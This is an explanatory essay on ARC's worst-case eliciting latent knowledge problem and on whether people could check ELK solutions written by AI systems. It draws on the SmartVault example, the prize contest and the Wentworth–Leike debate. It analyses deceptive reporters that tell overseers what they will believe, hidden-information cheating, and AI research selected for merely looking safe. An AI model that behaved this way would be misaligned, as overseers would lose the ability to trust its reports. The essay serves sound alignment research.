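# Can humans check AI-produced research on worst-case eliciting latent knowledge?

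## What is the worst-case problem, and why would anyone ask AI systems to solve it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the report. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. The problem arises because developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large number of parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by writing knowledge into it directly. Those parameters may come to encode facts that nobody can read from them and that never appear in the outputs.

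ARC wanted a solution for the worst case, meaning a training method that produces honest reports no matter how training shapes the system, without much extra expense. Nobody has found one, but some researchers hope that early, roughly human-level AI systems will. That would help only if people could tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one.

### The SmartVault

In ARC's example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that the owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

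People judge plans by the camera footage, so a plan that lets the thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens scores as well as a plan that stops the thief. Yet the predictor must in some sense have represented the trick, or it could not have forecast that the camera would still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible as far as it goes, but a clever enough plan might fool all of them, and an owner who keeps adding sensors is in an arms race with his own security system.

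So ARC adds a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to collect cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, reward it for giving the answers people give, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases people cannot follow.

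Two different reporters would pass that training. To describe them, ARC supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator, which is the reporter ARC wants, finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the action sequence and the forecast footage, and gives that as its answer.

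Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they answer as follows.

| Case | Where the diamond is | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | On the pedestal | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: clumsy theft in plain view | Gone | Gone | No | No |
| Later: theft behind a flawless fake image | Gone | On the pedestal | No | Yes |

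The two differ only in the last row, and nobody can put that case in the training set with the right label, because the people who write the labels would get it wrong. On everything else they have identical loss (the error score that training reduces), so the labels don't favour either. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) that a million cases where the diamond is safe and people call it safe don't show whether the AI learned "keep the diamond safe" or "keep people thinking so". If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

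Better labels rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. ARC considers having a person operate the vault, invent ways to fool other people, and label the results herself. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer then fails, because the operator knows about tricks that the observer misses. But a reporter that makes the best possible use of human concepts, checking for every software flaw a person could have thought of, still passes, even though it will miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

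### What "worst case" adds

Christiano and colleagues call the Bayes net a simplification, and they found it plausible that the naive training would work, in which case the human simulator might never appear. But they wanted a strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure). If a predictor could work like a Bayes net, however unlikely that is, then "our training strategy is not allowed to fail" on it. ARC tests proposals by this standard in what it calls a builder-breaker game, where one player proposes a strategy and the other looks for a possible case that defeats it.

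The other half of the standard is cost. Take the system M that a developer would have trained anyway, with loss ℒ(M). A solution has to supply a modified system M⁺, which can also answer questions, such that:

- training M⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training M;
- M⁺ runs in similar time;
- when nobody asks it a question, ℒ(M⁺) is close to ℒ(M);
- when somebody asks a question Q, M⁺ does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer A′.

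The quotation marks are ARC's, which has no formal definition of knowledge to put there.

The argument depends on the cost condition. Suppose AI assistants could teach the vault's operator new science, so that she could invent and label attacks that no unaided person would understand. ARC grants, for the sake of argument, that the proposed ways of training such assistants all succeed. Even so, gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge at far lower cost than any process like science. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, might cost much less to train than a model able to explain why a given protein folds as it does. Within the allowed budget, the operator could therefore learn less than the predictor has, and a reporter that simulates a very well-informed human would fit every label she can produce. Without the cost condition, one could answer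 that people should just spend more, but ARC worries that effective but incomprehensible systems will be attractive enough for somebody to build them anyway.

ARC asks only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew the facts. For example, an AI system must report that the diamond is gone, but one that models disease in terms of viruses doesn't have to explain viruses to overseers who believe in miasma.

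ARC wants a method that works in every case mainly because a weaker one might need replacing when there is little time to do it. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work at human level and break soon afterwards, and the failure may be hard to study, or even foresee, until the danger is close. If progress is fast, there may be no time to invent a replacement. ARC also thought the worst case might be easier to work on. A researcher can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and needs only one simple case where a strategy fails to reject it, without waiting for experiments on models that may be too weak to show the problem.

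In 2021, Christiano put perhaps 50% on ELK being solvable in the worst case, and 25% on major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. These were his own figures, and the report notes that its authors disagreed. The 50% is the chance that a solution exists, not that anyone would soon find it.

### Where the problem stands

As far as the published record shows, no proposal has since been accepted as a solution. The nearest thing to a public trial was a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022. ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and paid out $274,000 in total, including honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy only had to handle the counterexamples ARC had described so far, so the 32 prizes don't represent 32 solutions.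 A counterexample is a coherent possible case in which a strategy produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. ARC later described new counterexamples for the prize-winning families of proposals.

For example, Sam Marks's entry would require the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world does. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then on later attempts in half a second, a quarter, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses the movement. A human simulator reports a theft on every attempt until the last, when it abruptly switches to "safe". A direct translator's answers hardly change, so a penalty on abrupt changes ought to favour it. ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would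 then be a tiny change inside the predictor but an enormous one in what it represents, so it is the direct translator whose answers would change abruptly.

ARC has since approached the problem less directly. In 2025 it reorganised its research around a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes that goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The part of ARC's agenda closest to the SmartVault is mechanistic anomaly detection, a way ARC hopes to tell whether a result looks good for the right reasons or because someone hacked the cameras. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, reports that this is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

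In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues published *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the latest direct statement on ELK as a whole. They recast the problem in causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the variables in an environment together with an agent's decisions and its training score. They count an answer as honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. They prove that if the agent's training score comes from an evaluator that makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, then every agent that performs optimally is a simulator of the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the simulator, and nothing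 in the feedback rules it out.

This is the SmartVault worry, now with a proof, but the proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem about flawless feedback covers only strategies with no preference among agents that perform equally well. It would not apply to a method that looked inside the network and penalised whatever distinguishes a human simulator, because that method would have such a preference. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch of concepts that ARC regarded as a crucial part of the problem. They state that they offer no solution. Nobody has yet solved worst-case ELK or shown that it is unsolvable.

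### The bootstrapping argument

Christiano and colleagues had already described a way to avoid these difficulties, though they did not want to depend on it. They wrote that people who expect alignment to work out in practice seem to hold one of two hopes. Some think ELK will be easy. Others think it will be a real problem for superintelligent systems, but that developers can get by for a while with weaker ones, using methods such as debate (in which AI systems argue and a person judges) that break a task into pieces people can follow. The weaker systems could then bring about a safer situation, for example "by solving alignment themselves".

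This second hope has since grown into a research strategy. Jan Leike has a plan for automated alignment research, and Collin Burns has an empirical programme in the same spirit. By 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute were describing automating alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. The strategy's central reasoning is the bootstrapping argument, which goes as follows.

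1. Empirical methods, which researchers test on the systems they actually have, will keep early, roughly human-level AI systems honest enough to work with.
2. Those systems can do alignment research, including the kind that worst-case ELK calls for.
3. People can tell the good research from the bad.
4. So the worst-case solution can wait until AI systems help to find it.

Premise 1 is appealing because it requires much less than ARC did. A reporter that would mislead people in some remote possible case may still be usable in the cases that arise this year. Work of this kind continues. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) still presents ELK as a contest between direct translator and human simulator, but it offers a practical technique. The technique is to train a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tell it the evaluator's quality each time, and at deployment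 ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This only has to work on the models in use, not on every model that training might produce.

Premise 2 is relevant to ARC's fear that the interval between human-level and far-superhuman systems may be short. Researchers who work much faster than people might still get enough done in that time. As LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) summarises it, the plan ends with people handing primary responsibility for the research to AI agents once the agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks.

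Premise 3 is the one at issue here, even if the early systems seem honest. The evidence for their honesty comes from questions whose answers people could check, and "does this strategy work however training shapes the predictor?" may not be such a question, so asking the systems whether their research is any good may not settle the matter. Training an AI researcher on human ratings of its research also recreates the SmartVault problem. The system can learn to produce research that is right or research that people rate as right, and the ratings reward both equally wherever the raters judge correctly. Deliberate sabotage is a separate worry, because checking can fail without it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, pointing to the number of alignment tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

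Premise 3 is also in some tension with the conclusion. Christiano and colleagues remarked that if finding a more scalable approach to alignment will be one of the most important jobs for AI systems, people should do more of that job in advance. Doing so would show whether it is feasible and leave people better placed to delegate to systems that "may have uneven capabilities and need to be closely overseen". Someone who has watched many promising ELK strategies fail is more likely to see what is wrong with the next one. If researchers follow the conclusion and leave the problem alone until the AI systems arrive, fewer people will have had that practice when someone has to check the first machine-written solution.

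## What would a person have to check in a claimed solution?

A claimed solution to worst-case ELK, whether a person or a machine wrote it, would consist of a recipe and an argument that the recipe works. The recipe starts from what Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark, which is the architecture, loss function and training procedure that a developer would otherwise use. It changes the architecture so that the system can also answer a question in ordinary language after producing its usual outputs. It also changes the training, perhaps by adding a term to the loss, or by training the original system and then fine-tuning it to answer questions. The argument must show that the new system meets ARC's conditions on cost, performance and honesty.

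### What a checker can measure and what needs an argument

Computation and performance are easy to check. A checker can train both versions, compare the computation each one used, time them, and compare their losses on data that neither has seen, all without understanding why the recipe is supposed to work. But these measurements only cover systems someone has built, and the claim extends to much larger ones. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like the extra computation to grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses. A checker can plot this growth over several model sizes, but still has to extrapolate to larger ones.

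The cost of labelling is also easy to overlook. Labels need to be accurate because every mistake in them favours the human simulator. ARC considers a recipe that needs a billion labelled answers without a single error. It thinks people could perhaps achieve that with enough care, but taking such care over every label might cost too much. So a recipe that works only with perfect labels may fail the cost condition even if its training run is cheap.

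Honesty can't be measured in the same way. To score the reporter's answers, the checker must know the right ones, and the cases that matter most are those where people would get the answer wrong. Experimenters can build cases where they know the answer and the labellers don't, which gives evidence about the models they test. But the claim is meant to hold "however training shapes the system", including for models that nobody has trained yet, so this part of it needs an argument.

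A checker also has to ask whether a system that met the problem statement would be safe. ARC's "narrow" version of the problem allows the reporter to leave out some strange things. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, since people don't expect a fuller one. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and the machines make Bob say "Paris", the reporter may not claim that he said it because he learned it in school. ARC thinks there is a good chance that narrow honesty is enough, because people can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves if AI systems can keep them safe while they grow wiser.

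One assumption behind that hope is that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while an AI system pursues complicated plans. ARC also says that its broader plan for using ELK, even if carried out perfectly, would not rule out a system that behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed. A checker could therefore accept every step of the argument for honesty and still disagree with the proposer about how much danger the solution removes.

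### The builder-breaker game

ARC's method for checking the honesty claim is the builder-breaker game. Christiano and colleagues write that it plays a role for them similar to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. The following example shows one round for the naive SmartVault strategy.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: reward the reporter for correct answers in cases that people understand.
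2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail: the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to find in that test case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may object that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can ask for more details and look for an inconsistency among them, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

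If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise the builder has to find another strategy. ARC hopes the game will end either with a strategy that seems to work on paper and can then be tested in practice, or with a test case so hard to solve that people begin to doubt whether ELK is possible.

The breaker has a much easier task than the builder, because a strategy fails if it trains a dishonest reporter on even one possible predictor. The breaker's case has to be coherent, but it can leave out most details, since most facts about an imaginary world (such as who is president) have no bearing on the strategy. A reader who accepts the case can drop the strategy immediately.

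Checking a counterexample takes some judgment, because the builder can dispute whether the case is coherent. One of ARC's main counterexamples relies on gradient descent acquiring some knowledge more efficiently than any process like science could. Christiano and colleagues say only, in a footnote, that this looks plausible on the surface. A builder might still show that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, which would defeat the counterexample. So some refutations are provisional too, but both sides know which claim is in dispute.

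Confirming a strategy takes much more work, partly because nobody has a list of all possible predictors. Bayes nets are only ARC's first test case. If a strategy worked for them, ARC would try other kinds of world model and eventually look for the worst one.

A predictor might train a smaller model inside itself while making a forecast, and this inner model could have latent knowledge of its own. An honest reporter would then have to solve ELK again for the inner model. But ordinary training is an easier way to get an inner reporter that satisfies people, so the outer reporter might use that instead and end up with a human simulator inside it. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether matching concepts between two Bayes nets was 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%, so a person who had checked a solution for Bayes nets would not know how much of the problem it covered.

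In practice, ARC aims for a strategy for which it can't think of any counterexample despite trying hard. This is a weaker standard than there being no counterexample, and how much weaker depends on who looked for one and for how long. A proposal can also lack a known counterexample because it is vague. ARC says that the approaches it found most promising in 2021 had no clear counterexamples, but also that they were more complex and less concrete than the ones it had refuted. So a checker needs to be sure that a proposal is specific enough to have a counterexample before she counts the lack of one in its favor.

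### Penalising slow reporters

Suppose an AI researcher proposes the following strategy, which Christiano and colleagues themselves considered. Train the reporter R to minimise

error(R) + λ × time(R),

where error(R) measures how badly it answers the training questions, time(R) is the computation it uses to answer, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer the training questions perfectly, so the error term is zero for each and the faster reporter wins. The proposal then argues that the honest one is faster. To answer even a simple question, the human simulator has to reason its way through a whole human model of the world, whereas the direct translator just looks up the answer in work that the predictor has already done.

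That argument is sensible and may be right for a small predictor. But the checker has to notice that the number of steps behind "looks up" depends on the predictor's size. If the predictor represents the world point by point, finding the diamond means examining many points. The human model doesn't grow when the predictor does. The step counts below are invented for illustration. They assume the translator must read a tenth of the predictor's variables, at one step each, and that simulating a person's reasoning takes a million steps.

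| Illustrative steps per answer | Predictor with 1,000 variables | Predictor with 10 trillion variables |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Human simulator | 1 million | 1 million |
| Faster reporter | Direct translator | Human simulator |

Under these assumptions, the two reporters are equally fast at 10 million variables, and above that size the penalty selects the wrong one. Someone who tested the strategy only on predictors below that size would see it succeed every time.

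But the proposer can reasonably reply that the human simulator has to answer the training questions as well as the direct translator does, and some of them may require difficult inference. The predictor has already done difficult inference that the direct translator can re-use and the human simulator can't. If the questions were so hard that simulating a person's best reasoning took 100 trillion steps, the direct translator would again be the faster reporter, even with the large predictor. Christiano and colleagues take this reply seriously and accept that the direct translator's advantage might grow as AI systems get bigger.

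The breaker therefore also has to assume that the training questions don't require very hard inference in the human model. Some hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, don't separate the two reporters, because the predictor can't read the message either and both reporters fail. The strategy needs questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning, easy to answer from the predictor's finished work, and simple enough afterwards for people to label with confidence. Nobody has shown how to produce enough of them. The Alignment Research Center required contest entries to handle the case where human questioners can't think of questions hard enough to slow the simulator down, though it allowed that the designer of an algorithm might still find a trick for generating them.

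The penalty as first proposed therefore fails, and an improved version remains open. ARC says this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones in its report. A checker who stopped at the table would have rejected the proposal and missed an idea that might be worth saving, while one who stopped at the proposer's reply would have accepted something that doesn't yet work. Both mistakes are easy to make, and the second is the dangerous one if the proposer is a fluent AI system that has given the reply but not the argument that defeats it.

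ARC also worked through a more exact version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. To report whether a certain object is present, the direct translator must match every cell in the object's pattern, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of cells. ARC assumes that people observe larger objects more coarsely, so the human simulator's computing time grows more slowly. Even in this small world, the comparison depends on several stated assumptions, and ARC concludes only that the translator could be slower.

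The next amendment takes more imagination to refute. The builder now penalizes the reporter for the computation the predictor had to do before the variables that the reporter reads were available. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that rips some time later, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether people will ever see a clue, so it gets a larger penalty.

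The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the predictor can't yet tell whether the diamond will go. It can already tell that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it finds that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes earlier than an honest one. Anyone can follow this counterexample in a few minutes, but a checker working alone would have had to invent the thief who hacks first and decides later. (How far this gap between following and finding extends to research in general is a matter of dispute.)

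### When does a model "know" better?

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest a model knew A′ was a better answer to question Q than the answer A it gave. They use these signs in place of a formal definition of knowledge.

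- Q is plainly about something in the real world, such as where the diamond is.
- A and A′ are very different answers. "On the pedestal" and "gone" would qualify, but two close estimates of its weight would not.
- The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer Q correctly in cases where people can work out the truth.
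- The thing in question matters to the model's ordinary task, so that different facts about it would call for different outputs.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing, and the model gets a lower loss because it does.
- On this particular input, that same feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would get in some alternative situation where A was the better answer.

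ARC acknowledges that these items are informal. It doesn't claim that knowledge requires all of them, doesn't know how to test for them in an arbitrary system, and can imagine a model that meets them all but intuitively doesn't know. The last item is harder to apply than it looks. If the thief's fake image matches the real view exactly, a forecast of that footage scores the same whether or not the diamond is there. The breaker then has to compare against some other alternative, such as one where the tampering fails, and the list doesn't specify which alternatives count.

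Christiano and colleagues nevertheless claim that the game has "a strong enough feedback loop to make real progress". Like many people, they are suspicious of theoretical alignment research that has neither experiments nor proofs to correct it. But they say they only work with strategies and counterexamples they believe they could make precise, much as mathematicians write informal proofs that they expect could be written out in full. When they try to make an idea precise and can't, they count that as a failure and learn from it. As a result, they say, they very rarely get stuck on whether a counterexample "really" defeats a strategy.

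Yet the same report states that until somebody solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". The two statements are compatible as long as the failures are blatant. If a model forecasts footage of a convincing fake, uses the word "diamond" competently and then says the diamond is safe, a checker can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of knowledge. ARC says every approach it knew of failed this unambiguously.

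A claimed solution would be harder to check, because a good one would leave no blatant failures to find. Checkers would be left with borderline cases, where they might disagree about whether the model knew something, and the list above would not settle the disagreement. ARC expects this, and says that researchers will have made significant progress by the time such cases are even debatable. Even if that is true of research in general, someone deciding whether to rely on a particular solution would find the feedback weakest when she needs it most. Friedl and colleagues have since offered one formal definition of an honest answer, but whether such definitions can replace judgement is a question for later.

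The verdicts in ARC's report also vary in strength. One strategy has people compare the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise inconsistencies. ARC suspects that a bad reporter could always cheat by working out what people will check, and that this would take little computation. But it calls this argument "very far from watertight" and says some consistency check might still give the honest reporter a large advantage. ARC devised the game and had as much practice at it as anyone, but it still could not always tell which side had won.

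### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest that is the largest public record of people judging proposed solutions. ARC's staff judged the entries on paper, by looking for a counterexample. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, plus 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people and reports awards totalling $70,000.

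The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a strategy that handled the existing counterexamples, and $50,000 for one that it had not considered before and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. The largest prize it paid was $20,000, so no entry seems to have fully met the higher standard. The rules also advised anyone proposing a penalty to think of at least one concrete case with all the awkward features ARC had listed, and to confirm that the penalty favored the honest reporter in that case. A checker could demand the same of an AI researcher. Passing this test would show only that the strategy works in one hard case, but a checker could reject a proposal that fails it without reading further.

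The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results show how much depended on judgement. Eighteen people were named on the most popular kind of prize-winning entry, which trains a second AI system to do some task using the reporter's answers and rewards the reporter if its answers help. A dishonest reporter's obvious way to cheat is to hide useful information in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could practically always do this, so it gave only an honourable mention to an entry it could break this way.

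Better entries blocked the channel by stripping out the wording or by requiring answers to be consistent with one another. To break those entries, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide information in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it awarded the entries prizes. Whether an entry received a mention or a prize therefore depended on ARC's judgment of how much more pessimistic the breaker's assumptions had to be.

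Some counterexamples were doubtful. One group of prize-winners proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it held enough information to answer questions but not enough to work out what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered that the best compression might work by simulating a person. It then conceded that this may not be computationally feasible, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world, and that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. Another counterexample was disputed in the comments under ARC's contest announcement, where a prize-winner tried to rebut the judges' objection to a strategy of predicting what hypothetical extra sensors would show.

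The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not publish a count of the proposals that survived. Its results post covers the main families of proposals, which make up about 90% of the submissions, and gives a counterexample for each family. ARC says little there about the other 10% and does not describe any proposal as a solution. It also acknowledges "fuzzy judgment calls", slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and no doubt plenty of mistakes that it had no time to correct.

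The contest shows that a small team can refute many proposals within weeks, or at least find reasons to doubt them. It can't show how often the team was wrong, because nobody has an independent list of which strategies work. Some entries contained perspectives or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but ARC reports that most explored approaches it had already considered, and that people's ideas converged more than it had expected. An AI researcher might be useful precisely because it proposes different ideas, and a checker would then have to judge them without having spent months thinking about how they fail.

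## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

ARC took weeks to judge 197 proposals and still doubted some of its own verdicts, which raises doubt about whether people could judge an AI's proposals. People who want to delegate the problem to AI systems argue that checking research is usually much easier than producing it, so a checker can be much less able than the researcher. Others think the difference in difficulty is small in a field like this one, or too small to help.

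### The case for delegating

In a March 2022 post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment. Start-ups use the term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts or tell people everything it knows, so nobody would need to solve worst-case ELK before building it.

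Leike thought people may be unable to find a full solution by themselves but might still recognise one. He finds it much easier to judge whether someone's alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one himself. He wondered how good the best of 100 ideas from a future language model might be, or the best of 1,000,000. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

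In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People miss many bugs when they read code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. Similarly, in ELK, the example of a thief who hacks the camera first and decides about the diamond later is hard to invent but easy to follow. But confirming one bug doesn't show that the rest of the code is sound, and someone relying on a worst-case solution needs to know that the whole solution is sound.

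Leike also argued that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they won't adopt good ones from human researchers either, because nobody will be able to tell that they are good. In that case, ARC would have been no more able to recognize a correct solution from a human contestant than one from an AI.

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) thought AI proposals were less like human ones than that. One expected people to adopt proposals too readily because informal arguments with hidden flaws would convince them. Another pointed out that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe while being unsafe. Training a system to earn high ratings for its research may select for exactly that, so a checker good enough for human proposals might not be good enough for the system's.

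Someone else in the thread suggested avoiding this by training the system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for good reviews. That would remove the extra pressure to persuade. But the existing research on ELK contains no solution, so somebody would still have to pick a correct new idea out of the system's output, and choosing ideas because they look correct would bring back some of that pressure.

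### The client who can't judge the work

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink, and can't understand why the expert says no. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment over to an AI will be in the client's position. They won't know what they need, what to ask, or even what is logically coherent. Improving the AI doesn't help much with this, because the people are the ones who lack the knowledge.

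Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer, even though that prediction has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would notice this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

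The same ignorance makes it hard to choose an expert. A person without taste can't pick a good designer from a portfolio, and Wentworth argues that a person who can't tell expert alignment research from inexpert research can't reliably reward an AI system for producing the expert kind. Trial and error won't help if she never notices failures. He recommends learning the subject, particularly the parts about systems much smarter than people, and expects even partial understanding to help.

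Jonathan Paulson objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that the post's argument "proves way too much", because most white-collar jobs consist of outsourced cognitive work. Tim Cook couldn't have designed an iPhone alone, yet Apple sells iPhones that work. Wentworth answered that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually for reasons other than easy checking: the client could have done the work, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something so standardised that other experts would notice if it went wrong. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done any single piece of the iPhone's design, though not all of them. Both argued from anecdotes, so it is hard to say who is right about outsourcing in general. But a solution to worst-case ELK would be neither a standard product nor something its checkers had managed to produce, so it doesn't fit Wentworth's explanations of successful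 outsourcing.

A commenter called DirectedEvolution gave better examples for the optimists. Apollo 11 and mRNA vaccines were hard to develop, but anyone could see the astronauts land on the moon and come back, and a conventional trial could show that a vaccine worked. Someone who knew nothing about rockets could have offered a reward for a moon landing and known when to pay it. DirectedEvolution agreed that alignment currently has no such test, but thought ELK has part of one, because people can look for ways to defeat a proposed strategy.

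To show what he meant, DirectedEvolution pasted about eight paragraphs of the ELK problem into ChatGPT. ChatGPT suggested having the vault's AI system explain its actions and testing the sensors in staged scenarios. When he asked how an unaligned system might defeat these measures, it listed manipulated explanations, sensor tampering, adversarial examples and strategic deception. He claimed only that ARC could have judged these ideas the same way it judged people's entries, not that any of them were new. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the exchange seemed to illustrate Wentworth's point.

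Both readings are partly right. Anyone who had played ARC's game could have dismissed the proposals quickly, as DirectedEvolution would presumably expect. But the list of ways to defeat them might have impressed a newcomer, even though it contains no counterexample in ARC's sense, because it never describes a particular predictor. A chatbot's output from 2023 also doesn't show what current systems would propose, and better proposals would be both more useful and harder to judge.

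Simon Fischer brought up software, which customers can test by clicking around in it even if they can't program. Wentworth countered that his uncle, who works in the septic business, paid somebody to write an app to track his customers, and the app is a mess. Fischer pointed out that the uncle could tell it was slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle couldn't identify a competent developer in advance and probably didn't realise how much better the app could be. The owner of a human simulator wouldn't even see symptoms like slowness and bugs, because the simulator gives the expected answer in every case that the owner can check.

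Steven Byrnes argued, much as Leike did, that if people can't recognise a good idea when they see it, leaving alignment to human researchers won't work either. Wentworth replied that people who want to outsource the problem usually haven't tried to understand it very deeply. Holden Karnofsky, who hopes to automate alignment research, said this didn't describe him. He thinks people should work on alignment now, partly to be better placed to automate it. He argued that if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed with help from many roughly human-level AI systems, although he accepted that future research might need skills they lack. Wentworth said he hoped more people would follow Karnofsky's example. Wentworth and Karnofsky therefore agree that checkers need practice, but differ over how likely practised checkers are to succeed.

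In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy found Wentworth's points relevant but thought he had neglected the main source of hope, that people can understand ideas they couldn't have invented. If that were mostly false, she wrote, marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone who hadn't. The natural fix is to train an AI system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but she argued that nobody could reliably test whether that training had carried over to alignment research, because the testers would be amateurs at it. She thought outsourcing might still be somewhat useful to people who move one step at a time, reflect for a long time on each proposal, and have strong guards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

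### Easier is not the same as easy

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to one belief. He thinks Christiano expects delegation to work because Christiano believes verification is "easy" in some general sense. Wentworth disagrees, citing the objects in his own home as evidence. He says that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle, which he doesn't notice until his neck hurts hours later.

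One commenter replied that this was an argument against the wrong claim. The optimists say that verification is *easier than generation*, so a chair with a hidden flaw is evidence against them only if building a better chair would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another commenter thought Wentworth had completely misunderstood Christiano's view.

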